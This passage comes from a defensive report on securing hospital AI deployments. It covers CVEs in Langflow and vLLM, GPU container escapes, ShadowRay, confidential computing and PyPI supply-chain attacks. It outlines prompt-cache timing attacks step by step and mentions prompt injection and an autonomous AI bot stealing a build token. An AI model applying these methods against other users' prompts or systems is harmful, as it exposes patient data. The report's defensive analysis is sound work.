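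Langflow had further security problems after version 1.9.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another way to send code to the same public-flow feature. The developers blocked this method in 1.9.2. In early August CISA listed another flaw, also rated 9.8, that let strangers run code on Langflow installations with default settings. By late August CISA's list included six Langflow flaws. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) shows that attempts to exploit a critical flaw continued in October.

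Updating may not be enough to fix one of the older flaws. Langflow versions before 1.7.1 let strangers read files from the server, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who has already copied the key may still be able to forge a login after the owner updates, so CrowdSec, another security company, tells owners to replace the key as well. CrowdSec recorded 275 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaw between 19 and 31 August, long after it was fixed.

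### A key that did not lock the server

Operators of the inference server vLLM can set a key, in effect a long password, that every calling program must send. CVE-2026-48746, the vLLM flaw rated 9.1, let callers use the server without that key until version 0.22.0 fixed it.

The flaw lets a caller use the model, which takes up the owner's computing time and can slow the service for doctors. Unlike Langflow's flaw, it doesn't by itself let the caller run code. How much data is at risk depends on the installation. If the server holds only the model's weights, a stranger can learn little about patients by asking it questions, because the records appear only in other users' prompts. The risk is greater if the model was trained on patient records or the server has a second flaw.

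vLLM has had flaws of a more serious type. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, cite an advisory for unsafe deserialization in vLLM, the weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. A broken key check matters more on a server with such a flaw, because it lets in people who could try to exploit it. This is a good reason for Saint-Luc's arrangement, in which a separate gateway controls access to vLLM. If one check fails, the other may still hold, provided that nobody can reach the server by going around the gateway.

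### The hospital association's warning

In March 2025 the American Hospital Association, citing the security company Veriti, warned that attackers were using "a ChatGPT vulnerability" and had made more than 10,000 attempts worldwide. Veriti named health care, finance and government as the main targets. Scott Gee, the association's deputy adviser on cybersecurity, said the flaw was a year old and urged hospitals to include AI tools in their patching.

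CVE-2024-27564 is a flaw in an open-source program, not in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Tenable's *CVE-2024-27564* locates the flaw in pictureproxy.php, a file in a project by a developer with the username dirk1983, and adds that the repository's name is misleading. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) also distinguishes the program from OpenAI's service. The file is ordinary web code that takes a web address from the visitor and has the server fetch whatever is there. This allows an attack called server-side request forgery, in which a stranger supplies an address inside the organisation's network that the server can reach but the stranger can't.

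Hospital staff who used ChatGPT on OpenAI's website had nothing to patch. The problem affected hospitals where someone had installed the dirk1983 program, but AHA's notice didn't include the program's name for them to search for.

ThaiCERT reported 10,479 attack attempts in a single week, all from one internet address, which looks more like one person's automated scan than a wave of attackers. Veriti also reported that 35% of the organisations lacked adequate protection because of badly configured firewalls and similar systems, but neither notice gives a number of successful break-ins. Still, the flaw was rated only medium severity, so a hospital that patched strictly in order of severity would have fixed it late.

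### Are these new kinds of flaw?

Shifat and colleagues tested part of the idea that AI needs a wholly new kind of security. They searched GitHub's public database for security advisories that mention terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain" and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 software packages. They read each package's documentation and found that 84 packages, which accounted for 226 of the advisories, were mainly for running or connecting language models. Another 16, including Keras, are often used in language model systems but also work without them, and the remaining 33 had little to do with language models.

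Each advisory carries labels from a standard catalogue of programming weaknesses. The ten most frequent were these:

| Weakness | Times used | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | The program runs code that an outsider supplied |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | Rebuilding objects from untrusted data runs code |
| Command injection | 22 | Outside text becomes part of a command |
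| Operating-system command injection | 19 | The same, with commands to the operating system |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | An outsider's script runs in another user's browser |
| Path traversal | 18 | A crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Inefficient text matching | 14 | Certain inputs keep the processor busy for very long |
| Allocation without limits | 12 | A request can claim unlimited memory or other resources |
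| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 | Requests use up the machine's capacity |
| SQL injection | 11 | Outside text changes a database query |

All ten also occur in ordinary software, and Shifat and colleagues found no weakness in the code that was specific to language models. Langflow's March flaw belongs in the first row.

The study's design favours this result to some extent. Advisory writers choose labels from an existing catalogue, so they would probably file a new kind of flaw under the nearest old label. The database also covers software packages with version numbers. If a model obeys an instruction in a clinic's letter, there may be no faulty line of code to fix and no new version to announce, so no advisory would appear. The study is therefore good evidence about the code around the models but weak evidence about how the models themselves behave.

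Shifat and colleagues partly made up for this by labelling a random sample of 100 advisories a second time, using a list of risks for language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. Two of them labelled the sample independently and agreed well. Supply chain problems were the most common, with 44 advisories, but this is not very informative because nearly every advisory in the database concerns a component that other people install. The more interesting results are that 18 advisories involved prompt injection and 20 involved a model with more power to act than it needed, with ten involving both.

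In a typical case, an attacker's text steers the model, the model puts that text into a request to a tool, and the server passes the request to the operating system unchecked. Programmers have long known how to prevent the last step, and doing so stops the attacker from running commands. The attacker's text can still steer the model into making a permitted but wrong request, such as looking up a different document from the one the doctor needs.

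Exposed servers are a weak argument for a wholly new kind of security. Logins, firewalls and updates would have prevented most of what happened to Langflow, vLLM and the picture proxy, and hospitals already have staff who know how to manage these protections. The argument is stronger for cases where an authorised user has logged in and the model reads text that somebody else wrote.

GitHub's security advisories list the package, the severity and the type of weakness, but have no field for whether the software uses a language model or whether an attack has to pass through one. Shifat and colleagues had to work that out by hand for 133 packages, and a hospital's security team would have to do the same for the packages it uses.

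## Keeping customers' data apart on shared cloud machines

Saint-Luc bought its own server, so it decides who else may run programs on it, but a hospital that rents usually can't make that choice. Graphics processors are expensive, so cloud providers keep them busy by running several customers' jobs on the same machines. A hospital's record assistant may therefore run alongside another customer's program.

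Containers are the lightest way to separate customers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it directly on the host machine's operating system. The Linux kernel, the core of that system, limits the files, programs and network connections each container can see. All the containers on a host share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in a helper program with administrator rights, can remove the limits for everyone. Virtual machines provide a stronger barrier by giving each customer a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among them.

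A cluster scheduler and an inference server also matter for AI jobs. The scheduler spreads work over many machines, and the server may cache the results of earlier computation for reuse. All these parts are ordinary infrastructure software, not models, although some of this software exists only because AI jobs need graphics processors.

### Getting out of a container

A container needs access to the host's drivers to use a graphics processor. On NVIDIA hardware, the open-source NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access each time a container starts, by running programs called hooks on the host with administrator rights.

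*NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes a hook that took settings from the container's image, the file from which a container starts. Whoever built the image could use those settings to take control of the hook and, through it, the whole host, including every other tenant's data and models. This is another confused deputy problem. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8.

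To exploit the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). That is a real obstacle in a hospital's own server room, but on a service that runs customers' containers, anyone with an account can already run code. For this reason, Wiz tells operators to ignore internet exposure when deciding how urgently to update, and to start with the hosts that run images from untrusted sources. Wiz sells cloud security products and doesn't report any criminal use of this flaw, but it had earlier used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

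The toolkit has had serious flaws in three successive years. In 2024 Wiz disclosed one that allowed a full takeover of the host. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that an IBM researcher broke the toolkit with a single bug at a hacking contest in May 2026 and won $50,000. CVE-2026-24260 followed on 1 July. It lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Childs doesn't identify the contest bug, so the two may be the same.

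Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores the flaw 8.5, lists versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and offers no workaround, so the remaining option is to update to 1.19.1. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores it 8.3 and dates the repaired Amazon Linux package to 20 July, 19 days after the flaw became public. The scores differ because the two companies assume different attackers. Red Hat assumes one who already has a low-level account, which is the case a cloud provider should worry about. AWS assumes one who has no account but needs somebody else to take an action, which should worry a hospital whose engineers download container images.

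Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that a service shared by many customers needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. That is sound advice, but virtual machines can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a Linux kernel flaw let a guest virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company. Using the flaw to run code on the host worked only in the laboratory. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, an earlier report on what appears to be the same flaw, says that Vercel paid the finder, Paulos Yibelo, $50,000 and that nobody had confirmed an attack.

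### A scheduler that accepts anyone's jobs

Ray is an open-source framework that splits a large computation, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Its developers built it for networks where every user is trusted. Anyone who can reach the part of Ray that receives jobs can run any program on the cluster without logging in.

The security company Oligo calls this a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022). Ray's maintainers disagree, saying that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network and that operators must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. So there is no patched version, and a hospital whose scanner reports this CVE has to check its network instead of updating.

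Oligo first reported attacks on Ray in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0*, by its researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), describes a new campaign in November 2025. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed clusters and used Ray's own scheduling to start their programs on every machine in each cluster. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and held processor use to about 60% so that owners would not notice. On 5 November GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their code, and by 10 November they were operating from GitHub.

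Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand in the original research. As with the counts of exposed Ollama servers, the total includes decoys, and the researchers confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The campaign is better evidence, because they could read the attackers' jobs in the victims' logs.

A cloud provider that closes Ray off from the internet still has to protect its tenants from each other. If two tenants can submit jobs to one cluster, each is inside a network that Ray's developers assumed could be trusted. The provider has to give each tenant a separate cluster, or isolate each tenant's jobs with a barrier that Ray doesn't supply.

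### Testing guesses about another customer's prompt

Data can also leak between tenants without any intrusion. A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on it and the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the inference server can therefore store the results for the shared beginning and reuse them for the second prompt. This prompt caching can save a lot of money. OpenAI, for example, gives a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models.

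The server finds stored results through keys. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out how common inference servers compute them. The server cuts the prompt into blocks and applies a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint:

- key of block 1 = H(tokens of block 1)
- key of block 2 = H(key of block 1, tokens of block 2)

Each later key includes the one before it, so a match has to start at the beginning of the prompt. The calculation doesn't include the customer's identity. If a stranger sends a shared server the same opening text that a hospital sent earlier, the stranger's request uses the hospital's stored results and the answer starts sooner.

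Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a test of commercial services, using only accounts they controlled:

1. One account, playing the victim, sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that no real customer could have sent the same text.
2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. It asks for a single token of output, so the total response time is the time to the first token.
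3. The second account also sends an entirely new random prompt and times that.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, a statistical test compares the two sets. The researchers reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it.

In September and October 2024, researchers found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of those, unrelated customers shared the cache. The researchers measured how well response time alone separated cached from uncached prompts using average precision, a score on which random guessing would get about 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The seven services scored from 0.70 to 1.00. At OpenAI, unrelated customers shared the cache of a model that turns text into numbers for searching, while the chat model the researchers tested shared its cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes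 after the researchers contacted them.

Detecting a known prompt is much easier than discovering an unknown one. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to recover hidden prompts from open-source serving software. Their program guessed a prompt one token at a time and kept the guess that returned fastest, since a fast response suggested that the token was cached. It distinguished cached from uncached tokens with 99% accuracy and recovered 89% of the text, using an average of 111 requests per token. At that rate, a 100-token passage would take about 11,000 requests, which a provider could notice if it looked for them.

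A busy server makes the timing signal much weaker. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested vLLM on a machine with real users. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the result was 0.650 under ordinary traffic and 0.531 when he added traffic that overlapped with about 61% of the test time. He rightly doesn't regard this as a defence, since an attacker can repeat the test or wait until the server is quiet. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the leak also depends on prompt length, model size and hardware.

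Medical prompts may be easier to guess than most. Abu Bakar cites an earlier attack, InputSnatch, that recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting. Song and colleagues object that the method works only if the attacker already knows the fixed structure of the input. That is a fair limit in general, but a record assistant's prompts do have a fixed structure. If the assistant always sends the same instructions followed by age, allergies and conditions, an outsider who learns the template has only the patient's details left to guess.

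The direct remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this removes the interaction between users but gives up the savings from text they have in common. Providers seem to have accepted that loss, at least between organisations. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found that none of them shared a cache between separate accounts that called them directly.

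The separation failed when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its users' prompts to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider by default, so the provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer. At Groq, every test prompt from one user came back as cached for another. At Fireworks, cached prompts were about 0.04 seconds faster, a difference far too consistent to be chance. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the other user's cache. That is well below Fahey's threshold for detection, but random prompts should have produced no hits. The separation held when users supplied their own provider accounts.

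A hospital group can make the same mistake with its own gateway. If several hospitals reach a model through one shared login, the provider can't tell them apart. Even within one hospital, an access token like Saint-Luc's doesn't affect a cache in the inference server, so staff who could send their own prompts directly to that server might be able to test guesses about a colleague's patient.

### Confidential computing

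Encryption normally protects data on disk and on the network, but a program has to decrypt the data in memory to work on it, and whoever controls the host can read that memory. Confidential computing is the main technical way to prevent this. Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor and the provider's administrators can read only encrypted data. Recent NVIDIA data-centre graphics processors have a matching mode that encrypts traffic to and from them and stops the host from accessing their memory.

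The hospital also needs to know that the protection is switched on. In a process called attestation, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software as the virtual machine starts and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The hospital checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and only then sends the key that unlocks its patient records. If another tenant later escapes from a container and takes over the host, the memory of the hospital's virtual machine should still be unreadable.

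Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is secure. A vulnerable copy of Langflow passes the check if it is the copy the hospital expected, and a stranger can still attack it over the network. The model can still obey an instruction hidden in a clinic's letter. Encrypted memory doesn't change response times, so customers who share an inference server's cache can still use them to test guesses about each other's prompts. The provider can also still switch the machine off.

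Attestation also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone places a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacks exploit the fact that these processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result. Battering RAM used about $50 of parts and worked on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and worked on the newer DDR5.

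TEE.fail matters most to a renter because it extracted keys that sign attestations. Somebody with such a key can send the hospital a convincing attestation from a machine that protects nothing. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features. That is a reasonable limit for a chip, but it means confidential computing protects against other tenants and remote intruders much better than against a dishonest technician.

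The provider's buildings and staff therefore still matter, and they vary between providers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 brief from a US think tank, warns that newer providers specialising in AI ("neoclouds") may lack the mature security operations of the largest ones. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) criticise neoclouds more bluntly in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*.

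### Cloud flaws without a public record

The toolkit flaws have CVEs because the toolkit is a product that many organisations install, but a flaw in a provider's own service often has no CVE. The Atlantic Council argues that the institutions for tracking vulnerabilities were not designed for this case. Cloud providers don't disclose every flaw they can fix without customers having to act. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to issue CVEs for the critical ones, but the providers decide which are critical.

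If a flaw has no CVE, CISA can't add it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, so agencies lose that warning. A missing CVE also means that nobody systematically checks whether other providers have made the same mistake, although they often share open-source components and designs. The Council wants governments to create incentives and requirements for disclosure.

Providers argue that a CVE is mainly for telling people which version to replace, and customers of a repaired cloud service have nothing to replace. Publishing too early could also help attackers while the repair is still under way. Providers do pay outsiders to find flaws, and Google's cloud programme awarded about $3.6 million in a year. Some also publish flaws voluntarily. In September, Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in its container service, found by outside researchers at Accomplish, that could expose one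 customer's data to another.

Cloudflare Containers returned disk space from deleted containers to a shared pool without wiping it. SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage* reports that a paying customer could recover up to 60 kilobytes of a previous container's data, including pieces of databases. Cloudflare turned wiping back on, cleared the affected disks and found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

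This example weakens the case for silence, because Cloudflare disclosed the flaw after fixing it and gave attackers nothing they could use against its service. A hospital needs such a notice even when it has nothing to install, because it has to work out whether someone could have read its patients' data, and for how long. Severity labels are a poor guide to which flaws deserve a notice. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* rates a flaw in Google's AI notebook service "High" but calls it "critical" in its summary. If only critical flaws get a CVE, the choice of label can determine whether there is a public record of the flaw.

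### What a renter can check

Cloud contracts divide security work between the provider and the customer, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider usually secures the buildings, the hardware and the underlying software, while the customer secures whatever it installs and controls who has access. The division depends on the service. A hospital that rents a bare virtual machine has to maintain its own inference server, while one that sends prompts to a hosted model leaves that to the provider.

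Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes more than 2,000 servers on which an NVIDIA monitoring tool was open to anyone on the internet. At one provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed every exposed copy themselves, and the provider's security team had to contact them. The customers should not have exposed the tool, but the researchers found that NVIDIA's official package turned on, by default, the debugging pages that let a stranger crash it.

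| Concern | What a hospital or agency can check | What it has to ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | The toolkit version inside its own virtual machine | The version on the provider's hosts, and when it was updated |
| Scheduler | Whether its own Ray cluster answers from outside | Whether other customers can submit jobs to the same cluster |
| Prompt cache | Whether two of its own accounts share a cache | How the provider separates customers, and whether that has changed |
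| Leftover data | Whether it encrypts files before storing them | Whether the provider wipes disks and memory between customers |
| Hardware | The attestation signature and fingerprint | Who can physically open the machine |

A hospital can run Gu and colleagues' timing test with random letters, so no patient data is at risk, although it should get the provider's permission first. A positive result is strong evidence that the accounts share a cache. A negative result is weaker evidence that they don't, since the server may have been busy, and it holds only until the provider changes its software.

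For the right-hand column, the hospital depends on contracts and auditors' reports. US federal agencies can also use FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services. An operator that finds the answers inadequate can rent a whole machine, which removes other customers from it but not the provider's administrators. It can also keep patient records off the service.

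## Compromised software packages and release systems

A hospital's server, whether bought or rented, runs a lot of code written by other people. Most AI software is written in Python and gets much of this code as packages, which are bundles that a developer publishes under a name and version number. An installer downloads each package, the packages it needs (its dependencies), and their dependencies in turn. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps dated notes on attacks against packages, used Python's standard installer, pip, to list everything that two tools required. The resulting file was 519 lines long.

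*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language model projects and found that each imports about 39 packages, some of which come with Python. Where a project lists its requirements in a file, the file names about 12. Neither figure includes the packages that those packages need.

### How a release reaches the operator

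A new version usually goes through four steps:

1. Developers change the source code in a public repository, often on GitHub.
2. An automated build service copies the code, runs tests and security scans, and packs the result into a file.
3. The service uploads the file to a package index, using a token (a long password for programs) that lets it publish under the project's name. The main index for Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index.
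4. The installer on the operator's machine downloads the newest version that fits its instructions.

The Python Package Index (PyPI) does not require an uploaded file to match the project's public source code. Anyone who steals a project's upload token can therefore publish a malicious version without changing the code on GitHub, and a hospital that reviewed all of that code would not find the tampering.

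An attacker who can't steal a token can publish a new package whose name resembles a popular one and wait for developers to mistype the name. Most of the malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and developers create 700 to 800 projects there every day. Language models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented names.

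Taking over a package that people already trust is harder but reaches far more of them. Willison summarises a survey by Filippo Valsorda, an open-source maintainer, of 18 such takeovers in 2024 and 2025:

| How the attacker got in | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Tricked a maintainer into giving up login details | 5 |
| Stole a long-lived password or token | About 5 |
| Triggered an automated build that could leak its credentials | 4 |
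| Received control from a maintainer who trusted the wrong person | 3 |
| Registered a web domain that had expired | 1 |

In September 2026 the security team for the Rust programming language warned of attackers who invite maintainers to a video call about a job or contract and then ask them to install a supposedly missing audio component.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM, Saint-Luc's gateway program, passes requests to AI models but contains none itself. Because it connects to these models, the machine it runs on often holds the keys to several of them.

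The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a conventional security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran during each build. According to the security company Integrity360, an autonomous AI bot exploited a badly configured build process at Trivy in late February and stole a privileged GitHub token. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to distribute a copy of Trivy that stole credentials. When LiteLLM's build ran this copy, it stole the project's token for publishing on PyPI.

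In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the compromise on three of their own practices. All the build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as permanent secrets, and the build did not require a specific version of Trivy, a security scanner. Trivy does not need a publishing token, so separating the steps would probably have been enough to protect the token.

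The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware looked for passwords and keys in a program's settings, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7 the malware ran only when a program loaded the gateway code, but in 1.82.8 installing the package was enough to trigger it.

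People noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until the host machine went down, according to the security company Trend Micro. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) that by 13:03 UTC somebody using the owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the maintainer's account as well. An operator who checked the project's page that afternoon could easily have taken the closed warning for a false alarm.

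Sources disagree on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Willison cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, with the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is safer to use because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine.

PyPI's figure for the time between upload and quarantine puts the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM's notice includes scripts that search build logs for the bad versions, but their default search window ends at 12:44, so they could miss later installations. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious and covers installations up to 16:00.

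The download count may overstate the number of victims, since an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day. PyPI infers from it that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking the newest version available. Hospitals that ran their gateway from the official container image were safe because its developers had fixed the version of every package in it. A hospital that built its own image that morning without specifying a version was probably not safe. Some operators may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, because 2,337 other packages depended on it and 88% of them allowed the bad releases.

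### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

The PyTorch Lightning library handles the repetitive parts of training a model. A hospital that only runs finished models may not need it, but a research group that trains its own model to read scans may well use it.

On 30 April attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of Lightning AI's library. Hopper (2026), who writes a handbook on Python tools, reported the same day that the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the library, which averages 311,000 downloads a day. The security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the whole project. Lightning AI doesn't say how long people could download them.

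Lightning AI says the added code is consistent with a tool for stealing credentials. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that the code also publishes infected versions of other packages, which is how such malware spreads between developers. Sonatype, which sells software security products, attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account. Lightning AI's notice, last updated on 12 May, still described the cause as under investigation.

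The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* reports technical similarities to the LiteLLM attack and an unverified, possibly false claim of responsibility under TeamPCP's name.

Lightning AI's notice names both affected versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, but the OSV database entry that reproduces it, *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), has only 2.6.3 in its list of affected versions. A scanner that checks only the list would miss 2.6.2. The entry also covers the package "pytorch-lightning", whereas Hopper names "lightning", so operators should search for both names and both versions. The entry appeared on 29 June, two months after the attack, and automatic checks against this database would therefore have been little help in May.

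The two malicious Lightning versions and the malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching releases on GitHub. Comparing a package's PyPI and GitHub releases is a simple check that would have caught both attacks, though it fails if the attacker also controls the project's GitHub account.

### What an affected operator has to do

Updating to a clean version is not enough, because the malware has probably already sent the credentials to the attacker. A hospital or agency would first have to find every machine that installed a compromised version, including developers' laptops, build servers and the server that doctors use.

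LiteLLM and Lightning AI both tell users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen. For the record assistant, these could include the keys to the inference servers, the search service and any database that stores conversations. The hospital should disable the old credentials at once but issue new ones only after it has rebuilt the machine from a clean copy, because leftover malware could steal the replacements. Integrity360 found that the LiteLLM malware installed a backdoor that regularly fetched more code, so deleting only the package would leave the attacker with access.

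Investigators must then check the logs to find out whether and when anyone used the stolen credentials. If these included a database password, the hospital must find out whether anyone read patient records before it changed the password. An organisation that publishes its own packages must also check for releases its staff didn't make.

### Contributors who earn trust first

Rick Anthony Sr., who manages Amazon Inspector, a tool that looks for malware and flaws in code, described a slower method to Defense One in the summer of 2026. He said that attackers behave like real developers, publishing useful packages and regular updates until other people in the project trust them. AI coding agents make this easier because they can produce a reasonable-looking history of contributions.

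The harmful code may stay inactive until something later triggers it, such as the addition of other code to the same library. Anthony also expects attackers to target the AI systems that now review code, by supplying enough evidence to convince them that malicious code is safe. This resembles prompt injection, since the reviewing model reads comments and descriptions that the attacker wrote.

This account comes from Amazon, which sells a product that addresses the problem, and its staff named no package, attacker or date. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said he was particularly worried about China and Russia, but did not link either to a specific case. Valsorda's survey gives some independent support, because in three of its 18 cases a maintainer handed control to someone who turned out to be untrustworthy. The survey doesn't show how often attackers use AI to build a false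 history or how often they fool an AI reviewer. If Amazon is right, a long record of useful contributions is now weaker evidence of honesty than it was.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Most flaws in packages are accidental, and many go unnoticed for years. Liu and colleagues collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the 482 packages used by the 52 projects they studied. The median time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally.

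They suggest that packages used for language models get less scrutiny. That may be true, but 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities are in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, so the median mostly reflects how long flaws lasted in those three packages. Only TensorFlow is AI software; Django is for building websites, and Ansible is for configuring computers. A long delay also does not mean that attackers knew about a flaw in the meantime.

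Liu and colleagues report that 75.8% of the projects include a vulnerable dependency. This is 25 of the 33 projects that had a file listing their dependencies, not of all 52. Their method counts a project as vulnerable if the range of versions it accepts includes any vulnerable one, although a fresh installation would normally get the newest. A project may also include a package without using the faulty part. They acknowledge that they measured potential exposure and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the flaws. For a hospital, such a match is a reason to investigate but does not prove that there is a danger.

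The researchers could identify accepted vulnerability fixes in only 9 of the 52 projects. Half of the package updates came within 11 days of the repaired version's release, but the slowest took 502 days.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers of AI projects say about security. They trained a classifier that found 312,868 security-related posts on Hugging Face and GitHub, then read a sample of 753 closely. About 24% of the sample concerned the security of dependencies, most often outdated packages with known flaws. They found few practical remedies for problems in models and data, but many for problems in ordinary software, such as upgrading or replacing a package.

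Only 320 of the 312,868 posts, or about 0.1%, linked to a CVE. This low share exaggerates how much official records miss, because the study counts accidental failures as security issues. The most common problem in the sample was software that crashed or misbehaved because its parts were incompatible, and few such cases would merit a CVE. About 13% of the posts the classifier selected for the sample had nothing to do with security.

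The posts are still useful as an early warning. When attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into Ultralytics, an AI package, developers noticed that the version on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub and discussed it in public. In another thread, about Docling, the library that Saint-Luc uses to convert PDFs, developers worried about packages that send documents to an outside web service without telling the user. They did not confirm a leak, but a hospital can guard against one by blocking the converter's outgoing connections.

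### Defences and their costs

Operators can fix, or pin, the exact version of each package so that an installer never picks up a new release automatically. Pinning the version alone is not quite enough. Until 2026, anyone with a project's publishing token could add a new file to an old release, and a pinned installation might have fetched it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and its maintainers know of no case of attackers doing this. A lock file is stronger because it also records a fingerprint of each package, and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match.

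Pinning packages to exact versions also preserves old flaws until someone updates the list. Liu and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in 19.8% of exact version requirements, compared with 28.5% of looser ones. A hospital that pins versions still needs someone to review updates regularly, which is a lot of work when there are hundreds of indirect dependencies.

A second measure is to wait a few days before adopting any release. PyPI suggests three days, and pip has supported such a delay since version 26.1 in April 2026. A three-day wait would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM, Lightning and telnyx, another package that attackers compromised with credentials from the Trivy breach. PyPI quarantined telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes.

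Waiting to install new releases also delays repairs. Attackers reached Sysdig's decoy Langflow servers 20 hours after the advisory, so a three-day wait for a fix can be dangerous. Two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the delay for security updates by default. A delay also works only if someone else finds the malware during it. Socket's scanner found the malware in Lightning without needing a victim, but LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed a machine that had installed it. Code that stays inactive for months, as in Amazon's account, would outlast any practical delay.

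Larger organisations can run a private mirror, an internal server that holds approved copies of packages, and stop their other machines from downloading from the public index. This lets a hospital group or defence agency apply pins and delays in one place, and gives it a record of which machines downloaded a bad version. But somebody has to maintain the mirror and approve new packages, and staff who find it slow will be tempted to bypass it. A mirror that copies everything automatically will also copy malware, and may keep serving it after PyPI has removed the original.

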